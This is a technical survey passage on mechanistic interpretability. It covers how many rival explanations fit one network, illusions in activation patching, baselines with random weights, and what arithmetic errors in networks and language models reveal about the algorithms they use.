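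### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to find out how many explanations of a network meet the usual standards, so they used a network small enough for them to list the candidates. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried both of the usual ways to look for an explanation, which are to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, or to start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network.

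For the first method, they cut out every possible circuit and ran each as its own network. 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. This neuron is an OR gate if we read every activation above 0.25 as 1, but an AND gate if we raise the threshold to 0.75. Such choices multiply across neurons, and the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

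For the second method, they tested two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. One was "A or B, but not both", and the other was "A without B, or B without A". They searched for neurons that could stand for the intermediate values and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

The 85 circuits are less worrying than they look, because a circuit only had to give the right answers by itself to qualify. That tests faithfulness but not completeness or minimality, and those two criteria might eliminate many of the 85. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because they scored perfectly on the stricter causal test. But XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small random noise the researchers added, so even a complete set of swaps doesn't constrain an explanation very much.

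When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. (These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation.) Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

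In these experiments, researchers could not settle on one explanation by choosing the simplest. Méloux and colleagues also question why anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. Sternberg's memory experiments give another reason not to trust the tidier procedure.

### Is a redescription a rival?

Sometimes it isn't clear whether two explanations disagree at all. Recall the algorithm that compares two pairs of objects by way of B1 ("the first pair matches") and B2 ("the second pair matches"). Geiger and colleagues set it against the circuit that computes B1 without using it:

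- D1 = XNOR(x1, x2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(x1, x2), XNOR(x3, x4))
- C = D2

The algorithm failed the swap test on this circuit when we simply treated D1 as B1, but it passes if we define its variables differently:

B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2)

This works because applying XNOR twice with the same value cancels out. D2 is XNOR(D1, "the second pair matches"), so XNOR(D1, D2) gives back "the second pair matches". Anyone who knows D1 and D2 can calculate B1 and B2, and vice versa.

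We can now repeat the swap that failed. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0. To set B1 to 0, its value on (1, 0, 0, 0), without changing B2, we need D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, because XNOR(0, 1) keeps B2 at 0. The circuit then copies D2 and outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. All the other swaps succeed in the same way.

This is arguably only a redescription. The translation is exact in both directions, and a researcher can use it to control the circuit through ideas such as "the first pair matches". Geiger and colleagues think it is hard to demand more if we care about only one precisely defined task.

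But the swap succeeded because we wrote the predicted answer into D2, the unit that the output copies. B2 also becomes readable only after the circuit has computed D2, so it can't be a step on the way to the answer. The circuit therefore does not run this algorithm by Buller's standard, which requires the states of the two procedures to occur in the same order. With D1 stuck at 0, the circuit still gets every answer right, whereas a network that really used B1 would get half of them wrong. A defender of the redescription can reply that the breakage changed B1 and B2 together and that the two changes cancelled out. This reply is consistent, but nobody would have predicted the cancellation from the algorithm. The redescription is still a rival explanation, but a poor one, because it fits the circuit only after somebody has looked up how the circuit works.

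Geiger and colleagues say the difference shows up on new inputs. A child who has B2, a general judgement about whether the second pair matches, should cope when arrows replace the faces in that pair, because she only has to learn to tell "up" from "down". The circuit has no such part that could be applied to the arrows. In language models, Jing Huang and colleagues found that causal variables located with linear maps help predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, one task is to judge whether a price falls between two numbers, and an altered version states the price in Turkish lira.

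### An unrestricted map fits anything

The new definition of B2 was a modest change. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map between network and algorithm can be as complicated as we like, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden activations. Another is that suitable hidden activations could produce every possible output.

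Roughly, this is because a complicated enough map can run the algorithm itself. If the activations distinguish every input, the map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's intermediate values, which are then swapped. After the swap, it can convert the result into activations that lead to the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, much as an overly expressive probe can calculate the carry itself.

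(Philosophers met a version of this problem earlier. In 1988 and 1992, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on loose definitions of "implementing a computation", the claim that a physical system implements one is trivial. Many thought that requiring the right causal structure would solve this. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger argument of the same type, because it applies even when the definition includes causal structure.)

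Sutter and colleagues also tested this in experiments. Their main task was indirect object identification, in which a model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They gave language models from the Pythia family random weights, so the models had learned nothing. With non-linear maps, these models reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy. The smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm. In networks for comparing pairs, non-linear maps scored over 80 per cent with random weights. In the original experiments with rotations, the first layer had been easier to match than later ones. That difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

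Researchers could allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because the theorem does not apply to them. But a linear map will miss any value that a network stores nonlinearly, as the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues did. Once researchers allow nonlinear maps, according to Sutter and colleagues, they have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues also found that, in the Pythia models, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler during training. It may therefore help if researchers report how complex a map they needed and compare it with the one an untrained copy of the network requires.

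Geiger and colleagues see a benefit in the theorem because its proof shows how to control a network through high-level concepts. They add that Sutter's team had great difficulty finding the necessary interventions in practice, even though the theorem guarantees they exist. This difficulty gives some protection against accidental matches, but that protection will shrink as search methods improve.

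### A patch can open an unused route

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can change the output exactly as predicted by activating a dormant pathway, which plays no part in ordinary runs.

A made-up example with two neurons shows how. Neuron a is 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there isn't, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read neuron b, and they add ten to the answer if b is above 0.4. On ordinary inputs, however, b is always 0, and the network handles the carry somewhere else entirely. The researcher uses the rotation from the previous section, so she takes half the sum of the neurons from the source and keeps half their difference from the base:

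| | a | b | Effect of b on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no carry | 0 | 0 | none |
| Source, carry | 1 | 0 | none |
| Base after the swap | 0.5 | 0.5 | adds ten |

The answer rises by ten, as column addition predicts, and the researcher concludes she has found the carry. But swapping a alone would not change the answer, and neither would swapping b alone, because b is 0 in both runs. Distributed alignment search could easily find this direction.

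Makelov and colleagues conclude only that researchers need more evidence before they trust a subspace, not that they should give up patching subspaces. In this example, checking whether any ordinary input produces the patched activations would help. None does, because b is never 0.5. In the earlier example, where two neurons jointly held a carry and an unrelated value, an input with both values equal to 1 would have produced exactly the activations that the swap created. With thousands of neurons, an exact match is unrealistic to expect, so the researcher would have to judge whether the patched activations are at least typical.

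Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the definition of an illusion. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it, including explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its rotations. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. Their objections may well show that the definition is too broad and the problem less common than it seemed. But the two-neuron case remains possible, so a high score alone doesn't establish that an explanation is correct.

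### Harder tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested so many places, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were likely to look responsive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis found correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive, which a probe also predicted better than chance.

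A correction for multiple tests removes the correlations but not the probe's success, because a random network still passes on information about which words it received, and words such as "awful" indicate that a review is negative. The paper recommends repeating the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. If a probe scores 80 per cent on the trained network and 76 on the random one, training accounts for only 4 of the 30 points above the chance level of 50. For probing, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a copy from halfway through training, depending on what they want to rule out.

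This is a weak requirement, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. A trained network could meet it with a value that it never uses. The paper therefore separates two reasons why several explanations may fit. With probes, there is often too little evidence to choose between many possible models, and limiting the models' complexity helps. With patching, a network may contain several routes that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Limiting the explanation's complexity won't help much in that case, and researchers need more targeted interventions.

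New inputs can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on the old ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that has to choose a gender for the doctor when translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. The model is biased if the neuron represents "doctor", but may not be if it represents "male". Testing sentences like those in the training data can't show which it represents, but testing a sentence about a male nurse could. Similarly, a learned rotation may isolate a value that exists only on the inputs used to train the rotation. The accuracy on held-out pairs that researchers usually report doesn't rule this out if those pairs come from the same narrow set.

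It also helps to test an explanation against a specific rival. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss two studies of the same algorithmic task, one by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues and the other by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, that gave mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model. Both had looked valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria for choosing in such cases, and they give most weight to simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

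log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. In other words, no small edit would improve the fit by more than it adds in complexity. This penalises explanations that somebody has patched up with exceptions. It can't always settle the matter, because two very different explanations may both be local maxima, and the ranking depends on how one measures complexity. Counting the parts of an explanation and measuring the length of its description can give different results. Rivals that survive all this may still predict different mistakes.

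### Networks with a known algorithm

A test of explanations is easier to judge on a network whose algorithm researchers already know. Tracr compiles programs written in a simple language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so InterpBench, a collection that Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, contains transformers trained to follow a chosen circuit. In both cases researchers know the correct circuit, so they can identify a method's false detections, which are components it includes that the circuit doesn't use, and its misses, which are components the circuit uses that it leaves out.

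Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used such networks to check a test of whether two networks run the same algorithm. The test does not require identifying the algorithm. Since one network can fit many explanations, they compare families of networks. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

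The test, called Congruity, starts by making variants of each network. It changes components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm as it was. It then asks whether a variant of the first network is closer to another variant of the same network than to a variant of the second. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's. The test does the same starting from the second network, repeats both comparisons n times, and counts how often the relative was at least as close as the stranger. If the total count is s, then

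Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks run different algorithms, the relative should be closer than the stranger every time, so s/n is 2 and Congruity is 0. If they run the same algorithm, each should be closer about half the time, so s/n and Congruity are both about 1. If, over 100 repetitions, the relative is closer 60 times for the first network and 50 times for the second, s/n is 1.1 and Congruity is 0.9.

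For the check, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. With a technique from Gupta and colleagues, they made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their outputs revealed little about which program each one used. Congruity was high for networks with the same program and low for networks with different ones. It was also higher for more similar programs, averaging 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. This is a good result, but all 100 variants of a program derive from a single hand-written network, which might explain some of their similarity.

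Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share a circuit for this task and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models looked more like GPT-2 than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why. Models in a family also have similar training, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva used the earlier studies to identify which components lie outside the circuit, so any mistake in those circuits would carry over to the variants.

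### Audits of published claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how often papers address these problems. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a test result to support a causal claim. One such assumption for activation patching is that the patch does not open a dormant route. Lin and Liu also counted papers that used a test score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it.

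| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10, chosen by hand | 30 |
| Coders | 1 | 2, working independently |
| What they read | abstracts and main texts | titles, abstracts and publication details |
| Papers with a section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that let a score stand in for assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 or 26, depending on the rule |

In the first audit, six papers partly discussed their assumptions, and none contained a direct test that could have disproved the causal claim. Only two papers clearly separated scores from assumptions, and both were about how such tests fail.

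The second audit is bigger, but its evidence is weaker. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the zero in that column means only that abstracts don't mention one. The range from 19 to 26 comes from two ways of resolving disagreements between coders. Lin and Liu's strict rule used the label more favourable to the paper, and their permissive rule used the less favourable one. The coders disagreed often. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. When another coder relabelled the 30 papers, agreement with the strict labels was only 0.25 and 0.08. Lin and Liu say that neither audit estimates how common the problem is in the field. The audits still make it plausible that many papers leave assumptions unstated, mainly because the coder in the first audit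 searched the main texts.

Lin and Liu want papers to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. Papers should then list their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every route by which the model does the task. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate. Even so, listing assumptions takes little work, and readers who see the list know what to check, such as whether the model has a dormant route outside the circuit.

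Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that one round of peer review is not enough. Their main example is the conflict between the peer-reviewed papers by Chughtai's and Stander's teams. Only a third paper showed that each was partly right and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can add replications, failed experiments and criticisms to a study at any time, and where a claim carries a warning if somebody refutes an assumption it depends on. Much of this material already exists in forum posts and chat servers, where outsiders rarely find it. The platform is still a proposal, and checking other people's work brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope that public records of reviews and partial contributions would give this work more recognition.

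### Does there have to be one right explanation?

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever suits the problem. If an explanation lets us predict and control a network, it may not be a problem that another one does too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers a chosen set of questions about the network. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of the dispute over illusory subspaces this way. A direction that activates a dormant pathway may still be useful to someone who only wants to steer the output.

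This reply is convincing when the explanations answer different questions. A description of an adding network in terms of digits and carries doesn't compete with a list of its multiplications. But Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the level of detail fixed and still found many conflicting explanations. If no possible intervention or new input could distinguish two of them, there may be no point in arguing over which is right. Usually, though, researchers have tried only a few of the possible tests, and two explanations that are equally useful now may later imply opposite actions. For example, an engineer who wants to remove gender bias from the translation model should change the neuron if it represents "doctor" and leave it alone if it represents "male".

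## What do a network's mistakes show about how it computes?

A network's mistakes can help distinguish between explanations that predict the same correct answers. An explanation of how a network adds should also predict which sums the network will get wrong and what it will write instead. The overall error rate isn't enough to test these predictions, because two networks that each get 5 per cent of sums wrong may fail on different sums for different reasons.

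Suppose one network adds in columns but sometimes drops a carry. It may turn 47 + 38 into 75, but it never fails on 42 + 35, where there is no carry to drop. Another network computes the last digit exactly, separately makes a rough estimate of the sum, and writes the number closest to the estimate that ends in that digit. For 47 + 38, an estimate of 83 gives 85, but 79 gives 75 and 91 gives 95. This network can also get 42 + 35 wrong in either direction, writing 67 or 87.

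Either network could have produced a single 75, so one mistake doesn't separate the explanations. Many mistakes do. Say that half of the test problems have a carry, that the first network drops one carry in ten, and that the second goes wrong on one problem in twenty, too low as often as too high:

| Share of problems answered wrongly | Drops carries | Exact last digit, rough size |
|---|---|---|
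| With a carry, ten too low | 10% | 2.5% |
| With a carry, ten too high | 0% | 2.5% |
| No carry, ten too low | 0% | 2.5% |
| No carry, ten too high | 0% | 2.5% |
| All problems | 5% | 5% |

All of the carry-dropping network's mistakes fall in the top row, but only a quarter of the other network's do. One mistake in that row therefore favours dropped carries by a factor of 4, and five independent ones favour them by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024. A single answer of 95 is strong evidence against dropped carries, because dropping a carry never makes a sum too large.

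### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a good task for testing this on real networks because the mathematics gives exact predictions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 59, so that 30 + 40 = 11. They argued that the networks learned one of two algorithms, both of which give perfect accuracy.

Both algorithms place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 58 go around in order, like the hours on a clock. Other frequencies put them in a different order. A network usually has several circles.

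The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. To find out where the midpoint lies, let m = (a + b)/2 and h = (a − b)/2, so that a = m + h and b = m − h. Then

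cos(wa) = cos(wm)cos(wh) − sin(wm)sin(wh)

cos(wb) = cos(wm)cos(wh) + sin(wm)sin(wh)

The last terms cancel when we add the two lines, which leaves

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2)cos(w(a + b)/2)

The same steps for the sines give 2cos(w(a − b)/2)sin(w(a + b)/2). Halving both sums gives the midpoint. It lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, and that line identifies the answer, much as a slice of pizza is identified by its direction. But its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The network converts the midpoint into scores using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, and the result is approximately

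|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For a circle of frequency 1, the correct answer gets these scores:

| a − b | 0 | 10 | 20 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

For example, 45 + 45 and 30 + 1 both equal 31 modulo 59. The clock supports 31 equally strongly in both cases. The pizza supports it at full strength for 45 + 45 but only weakly for 30 + 1, because 30 and 1 lie almost opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is therefore close to the centre, where a little noise can change the answer.

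This weakness is harder to see in a complete network, which uses several circles, because where one circle fails, another can help. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely had circles with frequencies of 17, 3 and 44, which by the same formula are weakest when the inputs differ by 26, 10 and 2 respectively. To expose the errors, Zhong and colleagues reduced the input vectors to the two dimensions that contained a single circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero at particular values of a − b, compared with 91.4 per cent overall with three circles. The network that they identified as a clock kept 100 per cent accuracy with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not vary with a − b.

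The scores that the networks gave to each answer supported the same conclusion. On isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the first network's scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The 75 per cent figure does little to support the clock, because both formulas contain cos(w(a + b − c)) and the clock formula would explain about 80 per cent of the variance even in an ideal pizza network.

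Zhong and colleagues also defined two measures that do not require isolating a circle. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference largely determines the score, and was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two input vectors. The responses should be more similar if a network uses the vectors' midpoint, which treats both alike, than if it multiplies parts of one vector by parts of the other, as the clock does. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37 per cent for the pizza network and 33.36 per cent for the clock network.

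With one circle isolated, the clock network's scores varied with a + b, which fits neither algorithm. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network's last step, which turns the summed angle into an answer, is imperfect. If so, the clock explanation was incomplete, even though its prediction about a − b was correct.

### One algorithm or two?

Later work disputes whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as two ways to carry out a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the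 answer to numbers that lie close together on that circle, and several circles together leave only one number. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process in two-layer networks, where a majority vote across frequencies determines the answer.

This is compatible with the findings of Zhong and colleagues. Two circuits can use the same high-level method and still fail on different inputs, just as two people can add in columns but make different mistakes. Whether we count the circuits as one algorithm or two depends on the level of detail we care about.

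Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock doesn't arise in practice. They took the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong's team and, in each, analysed all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions contained more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, like the pizza's midpoints, rather than the clock's circle. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when a was close to b. The team then compared 703 trained networks of four designs. Networks with the pizza network's fixed attention were almost indistinguishable from those with the clock network's learned attention in where their neurons responded most strongly.

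This is strong evidence that the two designs begin in much the same way, but weaker evidence about the rest of the computation. When Zhong and colleagues cut their two networks down to one circle, only one failed at particular differences, and a shared disc in the first hidden layer doesn't by itself explain why. The dispute also matters for the axioms of Palumbo and colleagues, because the clock explanation of Nanda's network satisfied all four. If the clock never arises, an explanation can satisfy those axioms and still describe the wrong geometry.

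Work on the same task also shows that a network with near-zero accuracy can still have learned an important part of the correct algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks that were trained on heavily mislabelled data and answered correctly only 0.40 per cent of the time. Their weights still followed waves whose phases (the positions of the peaks) were related in the way correct addition requires. Idealised networks built from those phases scored 95.8 per cent. The researchers supplied the rest of the idealised networks, so this score doesn't show that the original networks ran the whole algorithm.

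### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, and they may not learn a single algorithm for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. Using activation patching, they found a circuit for the four basic operations with a faithfulness of 96 per cent, measured by the logit of the correct answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the circuit's middle and later layers were enough.

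They then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed a simple rule. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics.

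To classify the neurons automatically, they compared the problems that most activated each neuron with the problems to which a given rule applies. They counted a neuron as following the rule if the overlap exceeded 60 per cent. They classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way.

The explanation predicts which problems the model should fail if a rule is removed. Disabling the neurons for "the first number is even" should impair the model's answer to 226 − 68 more than its answer to 227 − 68. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set its neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems the rule applied to and 100 it didn't. Accuracy on the first group fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and usually fell less on the second. They suggest that accuracy didn't fall further because each problem draws on several rules. In another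 experiment, they selected neurons separately for each problem. Removing neurons whose rules applied to the problem impaired performance much more than removing the same number of random neurons whose rules didn't.

These predictions succeeded for failures that the researchers caused, but the model's own mistakes were harder to explain. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. If the model failed because too few rules applied, the problems it got wrong should have had fewer matching neurons, but on average they had more. The neurons did add slightly less to the correct answer's logit when the model was wrong.

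That difference is weak evidence for the explanation. If these neurons supply most of the correct answer's logit, their total is almost by definition lower on problems that the model gets wrong. We also can't use the difference to predict which wrong number the model will write. A better test would add up the neurons' contributions to each candidate answer and check whether the number the model wrote has the highest total.

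Nikankin and colleagues also point out that they defined the rule types themselves after looking at the plots, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

### Carries that are nearly due

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a model that writes its sums digit by digit. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add, and found that its wrong digits were often off by one. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, instead of working out each carry as a whole number:

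Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ is the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. According to Wen and colleagues, the model rounds down a noisy estimate of Φ, so it makes mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number.

This explanation and the dropped-carry explanation predict errors on different sums. For the tens digit of 47 + 38, Φ is 15/10 = 1.5. A network that drops carries may fail here, but noise in the estimate of Φ is unlikely to change the digit because 1.5 is as far as possible from a whole number. For 47 + 32, Φ is 0.9. There is no carry to drop, but noise may push the estimate above 1 and produce 89 instead of 79. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the probability of a false carry is about 2 per cent at Φ = 0.9 and 34 per cent at Φ = 0.98. When Φ is just above a whole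 number, noise can push the estimate below it and make the digit one too low.

Wen and colleagues report that the model's errors follow this pattern, with high error rates near whole numbers and low rates between them. The amount of noise can be adjusted, but it mainly affects how often the model fails. Because the thresholds determine where and in which direction it fails, there is little room to adjust the explanation after seeing the results. The team inferred the model's carry from its wrong digits by assuming that it adds each column correctly, and they checked that assumption separately.

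Similar mistakes occur in commercial models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 10,000 sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits. They counted a mistake as a close-carry error if the first wrong digit from the left was one too high and the next column added up to 9, or one too low and the next column added up to 10. If the first wrong digit and the columns were random, about 2 per cent of mistakes would qualify.

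Bie and colleagues also looked for misalignment, which means adding the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left would begin its answer with 567900. They required at least six matching digits, which is very unlikely by chance. Close carries and misalignment together covered 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's mistakes were mostly close carries, while those of the other two models were mostly misalignments.

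These profiles suggest different repairs for models that might have similar error rates. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser, which splits text into tokens before the model receives it, groups digits in threes from the left, so numbers of other lengths end in a group of one or two digits. Bie and colleagues think this may cause the misalignment. If they are right, we can learn from most of GPT-5's mistakes how it lines up numbers, but very little about how it carries.

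*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) shows why it helps to sort test problems by their carries. It separates sums with no carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320, from sums with one, such as 289 + 173. The errors that remained late in training depended systematically on the carries, a pattern that the explanation "the tens digit is often wrong" would have missed.

### Right values behind wrong answers

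A network can give a wrong answer even when some of its intermediate steps are right. Wen and colleagues trained small probes that could read the correct digit from Qwen3-4B's activations even when the model wrote a different one. According to their explanation, just below a threshold, the activations can still contain the right column sum and a nearly correct carry potential. They detected and corrected many of the model's mistakes by checking whether its digit agreed with these two decoded values.

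In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), Karim, Sheaib and colleagues found a similar gap in a task without arithmetic. Their prompts assigned a word to each of two names, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2. Filler text followed each assignment, and then the prompt asked for the value of KEY1. A model that writes "banana" has recognised what sort of answer the question needs but picked the wrong word. Karim and colleagues call such failures procedural hallucinations, because the prompt contains the answer and makes clear how to find it.

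On the trials where Qwen2.5-3B picked a wrong word, they trained a linear probe to read the right one from its final-layer activations. They did the same for a harder task, in which the prompt gave one name several values in turn and asked for the first. There were about 50 possible words, so guessing would score about 2 per cent:

| Task | Length of filler (tokens) | Right word recovered on wrong-word trials (%) |
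|---|---|---|
| Two names | 256 | 73.9 |
| Two names | 512 | 39.0 |
| First of several values | 256 | 35.4 |
| First of several values | 512 | 12.4 |

In the top row, we can reject the explanation that the model had usually lost information about the right word by the time it answered. In the bottom row, that explanation remains possible for most trials. The probe's task may also have been easy, because the probe reads the same final-layer activations that the model uses to compute its logits. It could succeed if the right word's logit was often a close second. Even then, information about the right word must have reached the last layer.

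Karim and colleagues also patched activations from runs in which the model answered correctly into runs in which it failed. Late attention layers, which bring in information from other positions, tended to restore the right word. Late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, tended to push the model towards the wrong one. Patching gives better evidence than the probe about where the mistake arises.

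Another experiment repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler in the two-name task, the number of right answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that distance matters, but not whether the model had the word and failed to use it, because repetition would also help a model that had completely lost the word. Karim and colleagues don't claim that the same mechanism explains failures on ordinary long documents.

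### Inputs chosen to make an explanation fail

When a network makes hardly any mistakes, researchers can produce more by using harder inputs, as Bie and colleagues did with 100-digit numbers, or by weakening the network, as Zhong and colleagues did by isolating a circle. But very long numbers may cause misalignment that never happens on short ones, and a network with one circle left may not behave like the complete network.

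A model's probabilities can also be informative when its answers are right. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) asked models to infer a simple program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The models answered up to 92 per cent of the questions correctly. Yet in 45 of the 46 cases where the models' probabilities were available, they were further from the exact Bayes-optimal reference than the probabilities of a baseline that chose each symbol at random. The reference depends on an assumption about which programs are likely, and the models weren't told this assumption, so the gap doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, but it does show that accuracy alone misses a lot of their behaviour.

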